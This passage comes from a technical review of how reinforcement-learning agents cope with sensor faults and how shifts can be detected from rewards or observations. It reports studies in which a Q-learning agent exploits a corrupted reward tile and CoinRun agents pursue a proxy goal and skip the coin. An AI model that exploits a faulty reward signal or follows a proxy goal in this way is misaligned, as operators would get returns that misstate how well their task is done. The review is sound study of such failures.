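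These are correlations, and failure might also cause a loss of plasticity. The remedies are a better test because they intervene in learning. They improved the final return on the two harder tasks but not on walker-run, and the relative advantage of resets grew with observation noise. At the highest noise level, though, all four versions reached about the same final return on the humanoid. Resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise.

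The advantage grows partly because of how the paper scores it. The score divides each agent's lead over random actions by the best agent's lead at the same noise level, so the advantage can grow even if the difference in points stays the same. A difference of 50 points counts as 0.1 if the best agent beats random actions by 500 points, and as 0.5 if it beats them by 100. This is a reasonable way to compare methods on a task that noise has made harder. Each setting also had only five runs.

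Value overestimation was more destructive than plasticity loss on quadruped-run with the most noise, where plain SAC's largest value estimates diverged and training did not recover. No comparable overestimation occurred on humanoid-walk. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, stable TD updates matter more than avoiding a close fit to early samples. Because resets help with both, their benefit doesn't show how much of the damage came from lost plasticity.

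### Whether training with noise prepares a policy for noise

Engineers often add noise to a simulator, hoping the policy will cope with real sensors. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested this with PPO on five simulated tasks in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 policies per setting, with no noise or with Gaussian observation noise at level 0.2, and tested them at several noise levels. The scores below sum the test returns over these levels, weighted by the spacing between levels.

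| Task | Trained without noise | Trained with noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1030 | 1787 | +73% |
| Walker2d | 966 | 1456 | +51% |
| Hopper | 593 | 582 | −2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 130 | 54 | −58% |
| Inverted double pendulum | 923 | 161 | −83% |

Walker2d behaves much like the cart with its smaller k. At a test noise of 0.2, the noise-trained policies averaged a return of 3036, against 2522 for the others, and at 0.4 they averaged 1304 against 938. With clean readings they did almost as well as the others, at 3683 against 3724. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that PPO lost return more slowly on HalfCheetah if the noise was also present in training.

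On the double pendulum, by contrast, policies trained on noisy readings failed to learn the task. When Zhao and colleagues also tested policies with noise in the physics instead of the readings, those trained on clean readings scored 7495, while those trained on noisy readings scored only 313. Zhao and colleagues warn that noisy observations raise the risk that training fails on some tasks.

The results of 2019 and 2022 therefore conflict less than they seem to. The inverted pendulum is a pole on a cart, the same kind of task that Glossop and colleagues used, and noisy training made performance worse in both studies. An agent balancing a pole can't weaken its corrections much without losing control. If the cart's displacement doubles at every step unless the agent acts, so that s′ = 2s + a + w, any k of 1 or less lets the displacement grow without limit. With σ² = 1, the best k falls only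 from 2 to 1.62, and the cost only from 5 to 4.24. Retraining removes 19% of the cost that the noise added, compared with 38% for the original cart.

The size of the noise probably mattered too. If 0.2 is the standard deviation, the typical error in the pole's angle was 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, which is large for a pole that has to stay upright. Early in training, when the pole falls within a few steps, the agent has few chances to learn which corrections work, and errors this large hide the effects of those corrections.

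Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, found that noise during training made no significant difference to how robust the policies were. Their agent tries to reduce drag on a cylinder in a simulated stream by controlling two small jets on it, using pressure sensors in the wake. They scaled the noise to the average pressure, trained batches of 20 policies at levels from 0 to 0.1, and tested them at levels up to 1. The policies trained without noise seemed slightly more robust.

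In this task, training with noise could not have helped much at the noise levels it covered. The policy trained without noise reduced drag by 18.4% with clean readings and by 17.8% at a noise level of 0.1, so even perfect adaptation to that level could hardly have gained more than 0.6 percentage points. At a noise level of 1 the reduction fell to 13.1%, which leaves more room for improvement, but no policy had trained with noise anywhere near that strong. In the cart example, too, the best response to mild noise is close to the old policy, and retraining at σ² = 0.25 lowers the cost by only 3%.

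Paris and colleagues attribute the small losses to feedback, which lets the agent correct an error at the next step. Having 12 sensors may also have helped, because if their errors are independent, the average of 12 readings has less than a third of the error of a single reading.

Differences between the algorithms are another possible explanation. SAC relies on one-step TD targets, whereas Zhao and colleagues set PPO to rely mostly on the rewards the agent received over many steps, which should make it less vulnerable to the shrinking gap between the two paths. They also trained for four million steps, compared with one million for Glossop and colleagues and for Bordne and Biedenkapp. But PPO failed on balancing tasks in both studies that tried them, so neither the algorithm nor the length of training can be the whole explanation.

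The results seem to depend more on the task than on the algorithm, but no study varied these factors one at a time. The policies in Zhao et al. and Paris et al. acted only on the current reading, so their results don't show what an agent with memory could learn from noisy training.

### A sensor that changes during training

Wibowo and colleagues changed the observation mechanism midway through training in their grid world, whereas in all the experiments above the noise was present from the first step or appeared only after training. Three agents trained for 250 episodes with the normal view and then kept learning for 150 more with the shifted one. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns values from a store of past experience. The other two, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), learn only from recent experience.

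The shifted view wraps round at the edges, so it holds the same information as the old view in a different arrangement. It contains no random error, so the agent has no reason to become more cautious. With enough training, the agent could regain its full performance. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

| Success rate | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
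| Lowest point after it | 17% | 33% | 54% |
| Last 50 episodes | 61% | 65% | 90% |

DQN had learned the most before the view changed, and its performance fell the most afterwards. PPO's success rate was still rising when the view changed, and it came close to that of PPO agents whose view never changed. DQN's stored experience may have slowed its recovery, because it contained old views that now meant something else. But A2C, which stores no experience, also recovered only partly, and DQN recovered best of the three when the obstacles started to move. The results varied widely between runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

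Wibowo and colleagues also report that DQN's success rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points immediately after the change. The fall is small because each success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 2 points. An average fall of 1.6 points over five runs means that at least four of the five agents failed the first episode with the shifted view.

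## Why reward can miss a shift, and what tests on reward can catch

Return is an obvious signal to watch for a shift, but it does not always reveal one. Because training maximises return, it should fall if a sensor fault makes a deployed agent worse at its task. However, the operator may have no rewards to look at, or the rewards may be wrong. The agent may also behave differently but get the same return, and a real drop can be hard to tell from ordinary variation between episodes.

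### Missing and corrupted rewards

A simulator can compute the reward exactly from the true state, which isn't available in the real world. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should keep a house clean, where cleanliness is hard to measure objectively. A frozen policy also runs without a reward, so engineers may see no need to build a way to measure it.

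Some tasks have a natural substitute for reward. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) suggest daily energy use or customer satisfaction for a controller that heats and ventilates a building. These measures are useful but slow. If a temperature sensor fails in the morning, the controller acts on wrong readings all day before that day's energy total is available.

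When the operator does have rewards, they may come from the sensor that has failed. Everitt and colleagues describe this with a corruption function C, which turns the true reward of each state into the observed one:

r_observed(s) = C_s(r_true(s)).

In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then always shows the maximum.

A sensor bias can have no effect on such a reward. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples receives a reward of minus the squared distance from the line, as measured by its own position sensor. A bias of +0.5 leaves the cart at position −0.5, where the sensor reads 0. The true reward there is −0.25, but the observed reward is 0, the same as before the fault.

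Independent noise has the opposite effect and inflates the observed loss. With σ = 0.5 and the cautious policy k = 0.1, the cart's mean squared distance from the line is only 0.013. The mean squared reading is 0.263 because it includes the sensor's error variance of 0.25, so the observed loss is about 20 times the true loss. Someone monitoring this reward would miss the bias, which does far more harm, and greatly overestimate the harm from the noise.

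Researchers sometimes define observation noise so that it affects the reward as well as the policy's input, as Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) do in *Beyond Expected Return*. The returns then reflect both changes in behaviour and errors in measuring the reward.

An agent that is still learning can increase the harm from a reward error by moving to where the error inflates the reward most. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. Goal tiles had a reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1, while one faulty tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. They compared Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, with an agent that picks at random among all tiles whose observed reward exceeds a threshold of 0.2. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps.

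| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.0092 |
| Random choice above threshold | 0.918 | 0.738 |

The observed rewards differ by less than 1%, but the second agent earned 80 times as much true reward.

Everitt and colleagues also prove when an agent can recover a state's true reward. Other states must provide information about that reward, and one is enough if it is known to be free of corruption. If at most q states are corrupt, information from more than 2q states is also enough, because the majority must then be right. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition when rewards can be corrupt, because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state.

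A badly calibrated sensor is also hard to detect, because its error is present in every state and its readings all agree with one another. The operator needs a second instrument; for the cart, a single check with a tape measure would reveal the bias.

### Equal returns from different behaviour

Even an accurate return reduces a whole episode to one number, and very different episodes can have the same return. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a breakfast-cooking robot that gathers its ingredients along a different path each morning. Its return may be the same every time, but a person in the kitchen can't predict where it will go. To measure such differences without using the reward, they ran each policy 256 times and described each run, for example by how much of the time each foot of a walking robot touched the ground. They then measured how widely the distances between pairs of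 runs varied.

The average return also hides the spread of returns. In another version of the example, one robot cooks a superb breakfast (worth 1) on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs (worth 0) on the rest, while another cooks a decent breakfast (worth 0.85) every day. Both robots average 0.85, so a fault that turned the steady robot into the erratic one would not change the average. The change would be visible in the individual returns, whose standard deviation would rise from 0 to 0.36.

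Individual returns don't help detect a shift if the reward penalises failures but not near-failures. Suppose a drone flies along a corridor with walls 1 metre to either side of the centre line. It earns 1 per step and loses 100 if it touches a wall. Its position is normally distributed around the centre line with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, which sensor noise increases to 0.25. If the steps are independent, the chance of touching a wall in an episode of 1,000 steps rises from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 16. But 94% of episodes still earn 1,000, and there is a 53% chance that the drone completes the first ten episodes after the noise begins without touching a wall.

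Continued training can also restore the return while the sensor stays faulty, as with the retrained cart that learned to subtract a constant bias. An operator who compares returns from before the fault and after retraining will see no change, although the policy now works only while the fault persists.

### Two policies that training reward cannot separate

Policies that earn the same high return in training may differ in ways that matter only after a later shift. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so a policy that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one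 that just moves right.

The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, and the agents learned to reach the end of a level competently. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agents generally went past it to the end of the level. They missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so they were not ignoring it completely.

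The experiment changed the coin's position but left the agent's observations as accurate as they were in training. The results therefore show a limit of training reward, but not how agents respond to bad sensors. A sensor fault could also expose a difference between two policies that earn similar rewards in training. For example, if a car has an accurate camera and an accurate GPS receiver, a policy that steers by the camera may earn as much as one that steers by GPS. The difference appears only when the GPS readings become noisy.

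In CoinRun, an operator without rewards could not have detected the shift from the critic, the network that estimates future reward during PPO training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found high values at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They also made the end wall passable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right, so neither tracked the coin.

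Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. A policy that ignores the coin then loses at most 2% × 10 = 0.2 reward per level on average. That difference was enough for training to favour policies that behave very differently once the coin moves, though it would be easy to dismiss as noise in a return of up to 10. A shift that makes a deployed agent miss the coin also lowers its reward, so the CoinRun result limits what one can predict from training reward more than what one can learn by recording reward after the shift.

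### How many episodes it takes to see a small drop

Suppose an agent earns an average return of 230, and assume that its returns have a standard deviation of 60 between episodes. A sensor fault lowers the average by 5%, or 11.5. The average of n episodes has a standard deviation of 60/√n. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm if this average is more than 1.645 of these standard deviations below 230. To detect the fault 80% of the time, the new mean has to lie a further 0.842 standard deviations below the alarm threshold. The test therefore needs

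n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 60/11.5)² ≈ 168.3,

or 169 episodes. If an episode has 1,000 steps, the agent takes 169,000 steps with a faulty sensor before the test is reasonably likely to notice.

Larger drops are easier to detect, because n is inversely proportional to the square of the drop. A 10% drop takes 43 episodes and a 20% drop takes 11. The calculation assumes the engineer knows the old average exactly. If the engineer has to estimate it from an equal number of episodes, the test needs 337 episodes before the fault and 337 after it.

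Flageat and colleagues report the spread of measured returns as the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the returns from their median. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 1.48 times the MAD. The table applies the formula above to their results for HalfCheetah. "No added noise" means that only the starting state and the physics were random. The observation noise was present in both training and evaluation.

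| Algorithm | Condition | Average return | MAD | Episodes to detect a 5% drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No added noise | 5656 | 151 | 4 |
| SAC | Observation noise | 2505 | 280 | 68 |
| Evolution strategies | No added noise | 2457 | 154 | 22 |
| Evolution strategies | Observation noise | 2782 | 193 | 27 |

The episode counts are rough estimates, because returns may not be normally distributed and some of the spread under observation noise may come from the noisy reward. Even so, the difference for SAC is large. When an agent's sensor is already noisy, a further fault can be much harder to detect from the return. The effect was small for evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random changes to its weights.

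Frequent testing makes false alarms likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 independent tests is 51%.

### The case for watching reward

Despite these weaknesses, reward is the only signal that measures how well the agent does its task, so a harmless shift does not lower it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, random noise raised the average return of the simulated Humanoid by 7%. A detector that compared the readings with training data could find this noise, but an operator would gain nothing by stopping the robot because of it.

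Reward can also reveal faults that leave the readings looking normal. In the two-door example, the share of "left" readings stayed at one half as the sensor deteriorated, but the average reward fell from 0.94 to −0.8.

A test on reward also needs no model of the environment and no access to the agent's network or observations, as Greenberg and Mannor (2021) point out in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. It can therefore serve as a check on other safeguards when their assumptions fail.

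### A test that uses the pattern within an episode

The 169-episode calculation uses only each episode's total reward. Greenberg and Mannor also use the timing of the rewards, because rewards in some parts of an episode may vary far less than in others and so provide better evidence of a drop.

The test uses reference episodes, recorded while the fixed policy runs under normal conditions. An episode with T steps gives a vector X of T rewards. Many of these episodes are used to estimate the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each step's reward and the covariance of every pair of steps. The test assumes only that separate episodes are independent and follow the same distribution. Rewards within an episode may depend on each other in any way, and on HalfCheetah the correlations lasted for hundreds of steps.

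Suppose a fault lowers the mean reward by the same amount at every step. The test then computes the weighted sum

S = **1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

where **1** is a vector of ones, and raises an alarm if S falls below a threshold. Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards are normally distributed, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects such a drop more often.

If the steps are uncorrelated, each step's weight is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the agent with an average return of 230 and a standard deviation of 60 has episodes whose two halves are independent. The reward has a standard deviation of 6 in the first half and 59.7 in the second, which combine to give 60 for the whole episode. The fault lowers the average reward in each half by 5.75. A test on the total still needs 169 episodes, because the noise in the second half hides the drop in the first. The weighted test relies almost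 entirely on the first half and needs only 7 episodes.

Correlation between rewards can make a weight negative. If the rewards at two steps have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1.6, their weights are 1.67 and −0.42. The test uses the second reward mainly to estimate the random error that both rewards share, and subtracts that estimate from the first reward.

The saving in episodes follows from the covariance matrix:

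G² = (**1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ **1**)(**1**ᵀ Σ **1**)/T².

In the example with two halves, G² is about 25, the ratio of 169 to 7 before rounding. Greenberg and Mannor prove that G² is never below 1. If the drop is uniform and there are enough episodes, the weighted test is therefore at least as powerful as a test on the mean, even if the rewards are not normal. For faults that affect only part of an episode, they propose a second version that transforms the rewards with Σ⁻¹ in the same way but adds up only the lowest values (the lowest 90% in their experiments).

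A monitor has to repeat the test many times, so the researchers also needed a way to control false alarms. Their method is a bootstrap, which means that it draws new samples from existing data:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference data and join them into a long artificial run. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them.
2. Carry out every test that the monitor would make during this run, and keep the smallest p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as low under normal conditions.
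3. Repeat this many times, and set the alarm threshold at the value that only 5% of the smallest p-values fall below.

The monitor can use several lookback periods at once, because step 2 includes all of its tests. On HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor used periods of 5 and 50 episodes. The 5-episode period quickly detected a 30% increase in the penalty for applying force, but detecting a 10% increase required the 50-episode period.

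They tested the method on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with 100 runs for each change in conditions. Each run lasted 30 episodes on Pendulum and Humanoid and 50 on HalfCheetah. False alarms occurred in close to 5% of runs, as intended. At this rate, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with longer monitoring and reaches about 64% over 1,000 HalfCheetah episodes, or 20 runs.

In 100% of runs, the new tests detected higher force costs in all three environments and random noise in the pendulum's actions, usually within a few episodes. Three standard tests on the same rewards had very poor detection rates for these changes: a test on the mean, the CUSUM test, which accumulates deviations over time, and Hotelling's test, which looks for a change in the mean vector in any direction. On Pendulum, the test on the mean failed even when the force cost tripled. On HalfCheetah, the standard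 tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes, because noise in the later rewards hid the drop in reward.

The results are impressive, but the conditions partly favoured the method. Raising the force cost, which is a term in the reward formula, does not change what a frozen policy does. It lowers the rewards fairly evenly, which is close to the case for which the test is optimal. Action noise is a better stand-in for a bad sensor, since noisy readings also make a policy's actions random. But none of the experiments disturbed the observations, so they provide no direct evidence about observation noise, bias or delay.

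The variance of the pendulum's rewards differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so a few steps carried almost all the weight. With a longer pole, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so both new tests could fail to detect the change. With a shorter pole, the tests raised an alarm even when the total reward had increased. Greenberg and Mannor count this as an advantage because an alarm can expose a change before the change does damage, but an operator who cares only about performance would call it a false alarm.

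To address this, they run the test on the mean, Hotelling's test and the partial version side by side, using the bootstrap to set a common threshold. This combination was never much worse than the best of the three. The main experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 episodes of reference data, but 300 were enough for reasonable results on HalfCheetah.

### Following the return over time

Fujimoto and colleagues assume that a shift exists and measure how much harm it does, rather than trying to detect it. They illustrate the need for this with three imaginary agents in an environment that gradually gets worse. One keeps the same return throughout, another declines slowly, and a third starts with the highest return and ends with the lowest. All three have an average return of 10 over the whole period, so the average makes them look equally good.

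If the experimenter controls the shift, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend a comparison with a control group. One group of runs encounters the shift halfway through and the other never does. The effect is the "difference in differences":

effect = (shifted group after − shifted group before) − (control group after − control group before).

In a deterministic simulator with fixed random seeds, the two groups are identical until the shift, so the shift must cause any later difference between them. Adding up these differences over the episodes gives the cumulative loss.

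A control run can also remove some of the variation between episodes. If the differences in return between matched episodes had a standard deviation of only 10, five pairs would be enough to detect the drop of 11.5 that took 169 episodes before. The reduction may be much smaller in practice, because a disturbed agent soon reaches different states from its control.

Where the experimenter can't control the shift, the researchers fit a trend to the recorded returns and forecast the next 100 episodes. They use Holt's damped method, which estimates the current level L and the current change per episode b, and gradually flattens the trend. The forecast for h episodes ahead is

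L + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)b,

with a damping factor φ between 0 and 1. One agent counts as significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and their 99% prediction intervals do not overlap. The researchers chose 99% because 95% intervals from this method tend to be too narrow.

The damping suits a loss that levels off, but not one caused by a sensor that keeps drifting. With a level of 200, a loss of 1 per episode and φ = 0.9, the forecast never falls below 191. If the return kept falling by 1 per episode, it would reach 100 after 100 episodes.

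Fujimoto and colleagues applied both methods to pretrained PPO and A2C agents playing Atari video games, while attacking the images with small, deliberately chosen changes. When the attack ran continuously from the halfway point, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse. When attacks came at random moments, PPO had the higher forecast, although the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. The researchers suggest that PPO recovers well between attacks. The ranking of two agents can therefore depend on whether a fault is permanent or intermittent.

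Not every shift in these experiments showed up in the return. In Asteroids and Road Runner, the attacks did not reduce A2C's cumulative return. In a simulated power grid run by five cooperating agents, replacing one or two of them with agents from another trained group had little effect on return, but replacing three reduced it dramatically. An operator who watched only the return could have missed the first two replacements.

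### Which gaps the tests close

The weighted test handles variation between episodes best, but only if rewards vary more at some steps than at others or are correlated across steps. If the rewards of the agent with return 230 were equally variable at every step and independent of each other, all the weights would be the same and the test would still need 169 episodes. The test can also catch some changes in behaviour that leave the return unchanged. If a fault moves reward from a heavily weighted step to a lightly weighted one, S falls even though the return stays the same. The test cannot distinguish two behaviours that earn the same rewards at the same steps.

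The engineer can't set up this test for the drone in the corridor. Almost every reference episode gives a reward of exactly 1 at each step, so the estimated covariance matrix is likely to be all zeros and so have no inverse. Subtracting the squared distance from the centre line from the reward would help. The increase in the drone's spread would then lower the return by 22.5 over 1,000 steps. If the steps are independent, this return has a standard deviation of less than 3, so one episode without a crash would be enough to show the fault.

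If the agent keeps learning, the weighted test no longer applies, because the test's reference data describe a fixed policy. The cumulative loss in the method of Fujimoto and colleagues still includes the period before the return recovered, but only an experimenter with a control run can use it.

Neither method can make up for rewards that are missing or come from the faulty sensor, since both assume the recorded rewards are correct. The weighted test may, however, make it practical to measure reward accurately from time to time. Everitt and colleagues mention that designers can make virtually sure the reward is correct in a laboratory. A robot could return there for a check under external cameras, which is far more practical with seven episodes than with 169. The engineer would also need reference episodes from the same laboratory, recorded while the robot's sensors still worked.

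## Detecting a shift from the stream of observations

A monitor can always record a deployed agent's observations because the policy needs them to act, whereas rewards may be unavailable. A detector learns from data recorded in normal operation, then gives each later step or episode an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors score each observation by itself. Others compare batches of observations or use the order in which they arrive.

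### Scoring one reading at a time

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a reading x lies from the average normal reading μ. It allows for how much each channel normally varies and how the channels vary together:

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal readings. Suppose two channels each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The reading (2, 2) scores 4.2 and the reading (2, −2) scores 80, although 2 and −2 are equally common in each channel. The distance can therefore detect a change in the correlation even if each channel looks normal on its own.

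The squared Mahalanobis distance describes all normal readings by one centre and one ellipse, so it can miss an abnormal reading that falls near the centre. Suppose a sensor reports the angle of a steadily turning wheel as a cosine and a sine. Every normal reading lies on a circle of radius 1 and scores 2. If the sensor fails and the software fills the gap with zeros, the reading is (0, 0), which never occurred in training. But (0, 0) is the average of the normal readings, so it scores 0, the lowest possible value.

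Kernel density estimation can handle the wheel. It places a small bump K, such as a bell curve, on each of the n normal readings and adds the bumps up to estimate how common readings near x are:

p̂(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h), score(x) = −log p̂(x)

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps, and d is the number of channels. If the bumps are narrow, none of them reaches the centre of the circle, so (0, 0) gets a very high score.

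Density estimates get worse as the number of channels grows. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on 30 episodes of up to 500 steps from a simulated lunar lander with eight channels, which gives at most 15,000 readings. If those readings filled their range evenly, a box covering a fifth of each channel's range would contain 600 readings with two channels but only 0.04 on average with eight, so almost every normal reading would look isolated. Real readings cluster, which makes the problem less severe, but Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, also warns that limited data make densities hard to estimate in many dimensions.

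An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a reading into a short code, f(x), and then reconstructs the reading from the code with a second function, g. The score is the reconstruction error:

score(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The network trains only on normal readings, so it should reconstruct abnormal ones badly. Mittag and colleagues caution that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct abnormal readings well too. For example, suppose a very simple autoencoder encodes the two correlated channels as their average and outputs that average for both. The reading (2, 2) then has a squared error of 0, and (2, −2) has a squared error of 8. But (100, 100) also has an error of 0, even if it is far from every reading in the training data.

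All three detectors ignore the order of the readings, so shuffling an episode would not change any reading's score. They also respond weakly to small shifts. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) sets the alarm threshold for most detectors at the 95th percentile of the scores on normal data, so 5% of normal readings exceed it. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to a single channel with Gaussian readings of variance 1 raises the share above the threshold only to 8%. In an episode of 500 steps, that is about 40 alarms instead of 25.

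### Comparing batches of readings

Some changes are detectable only in a batch of readings. A two-sample test compares a batch from normal operation with a recent batch and estimates how often a difference at least as large would arise by chance. For one channel, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of readings at or below each value. Ginsberg notes that this test can detect any kind of difference, but that this generality lowers its power.

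Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also works with many channels. It needs a kernel κ(x, y), a measure of similarity such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is 1 for identical readings and close to 0 for distant ones. For normal readings x and recent readings y,

MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y).

If the two batches come from the same distribution, readings are about as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to 0. With this kernel and unlimited data, MMD is exactly 0 only if the two distributions are identical. Some shifts still produce very small values. For a normally distributed signal with variance 1, a constant bias of 0.5 gives an MMD² of 0.047. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.0025, which is 19 times smaller.

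A permutation test can set the alarm threshold for MMD. The engineer pools both batches, splits the pool at random into two new batches, recomputes MMD, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the MMD value that only 5% of the splits exceed. The test is valid if the readings are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely when nothing has changed.

Successive observations are not exchangeable, because the state at one step largely determines the state at the next. Suppose a signal has variance 1, and the correlation between its readings is 0.99 at one step apart and falls by a further 1% with each extra step. The average of 1,000 successive readings then has a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.03 for independent readings, because the signal often stays on one side of 0 for a long time. A test that assumes independence when comparing the averages of two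 such batches raises a false alarm 88% of the time instead of 5%.

Kernel tests have the same problem. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) explain in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* that shuffling a time series destroys its dependence over time and so produces too many false positives. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) demonstrates this for a related test for dependence between three series. With 1,000 readings per series, the permutation method's false-positive rate rose far above the intended 5% as the dependence over time grew.

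Chwialkowski and colleagues propose a remedy, the wild bootstrap, which leaves the readings in order. It multiplies the terms of the test statistic by random numbers that change slowly over time, and repeats this with new random numbers to estimate how large the statistic becomes by chance. In the three-variable experiment, this method kept the false positive rate within the 5% limit.

The wild bootstrap requires the process to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and the dependence between readings to fade as they get further apart. *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) describes the second condition as a time lag beyond which readings are independent. Many episodes aren't stationary. A lander, for example, starts high up and ends on the ground. Mittag and colleagues found that detector scores drift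 within an episode even on normal data. One solution is to compare each score with normal scores from the same step of other episodes. Another is to draw whole episodes, as Greenberg and Mannor did with rewards.

### Why the order of readings matters

The dependence that spoils two-sample tests is also useful evidence. Take the same signal again, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and suppose the sensor gains independent noise of variance 0.25. The variance of the readings rises to 1.25. The measured variance of n independent, normally distributed readings has a standard deviation of about √(2/n) before the fault and 1.25√(2/n) after it. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection therefore needs

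n = 2 × ((1.645 + 0.842 × 1.25)/0.25)² ≈ 233

independent readings. Counting how many readings exceed the 95% threshold would take about 390. But the readings of this signal aren't independent, and the variance test would need nearly 20,000 of them in a row.

The differences between successive readings are far more informative. Without noise, their variance is 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02. Each difference contains two independent errors, so the noise adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and raises the variance to 0.52, which is 26 times as large. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on a single difference detects the noise 70% of the time, and a test on the differences from two separate pairs of readings detects it 89% of the time.

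The table shows how several faults affect the two variances, assuming that the agent's behaviour doesn't change. It leaves out the moment when each fault begins.

| Fault | Variance of readings | Variance of successive differences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.02 |
| Independent noise, variance 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| Noise of variance 0.25 with correlation 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.045 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 1 | 2 |
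| Constant bias of 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Delay of 5 steps | 1 | 0.02 |

The differences between consecutive readings work well for detecting independent noise because the signal changes slowly. If the correlation of the signal were 0.5, the noise would raise the variance of the differences by only half. Slowly changing noise also largely cancels in the differences, and a constant bias cancels completely after the first faulty reading.

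### Accumulating evidence

A bias too small to stand out in one reading can still show up in a long run of them. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − c)

Here eₜ is the monitored quantity and ν is its normal average. The slack c makes the sum gₜ tend to fall back to 0 in normal operation. The detector raises an alarm when gₜ passes a threshold.

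Suppose the readings are independent with variance 1, and a bias of 0.5 sets in. With a slack of 0.25 and a threshold of 8, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 740 steps and detects the bias after 29 steps on average. A rule that raises an alarm at any reading above 3 has the same false-alarm rate but takes 161 steps on average to detect the bias.

This advantage depends on the readings being nearly independent. When the signal with correlation 0.99 is at 1, an ordinary value, it needs about 69 steps to fall to 0.5. By the time it drops below the slack, it has typically added 40 to the sum, five times the threshold. An engineer can avoid such false alarms by applying CUSUM to a quantity that is less correlated over time, such as the squared successive differences.

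A more general approach computes several features of the last few readings, such as the mean, spread and successive differences, and scores them together against normal operation. Mittag and colleagues use these three features for each channel. A longer window gives steadier features, but it also retains normal readings from before a fault for longer, which can delay the alarm.

### DEXTER

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) extended the feature approach in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that most earlier benchmarks used either noise that is independent from step to step or constant changes such as different gravity, while real faults often cause persistent errors. Dust on a camera lens, for example, affects every image in a similar way. They expected detectors that check one step at a time to miss small errors of this kind.

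The argument is fair for many tests of the time, but a 2021 benchmark by Danesh and Fern already included sensor drift and calibration failure, which both produce errors that are strongly correlated over time.

Their detector, DEXTER, works as follows:

1. Divide the normal data into windows of 10 steps, separately for each channel.
2. Compute a large set of features for each window with tsfresh, a software library. The features include the median, the number of peaks, correlations at different time lags and properties of the frequency spectrum. There are 794 features per window.
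3. Fit an isolation forest to the features of each channel. This is a collection of random trees that repeatedly split the data at random values. An unusual window tends to end up alone after fewer splits, which gives it a higher anomaly score.
4. During operation, compute the features of the last 10 readings at each step and average the scores over all channels.

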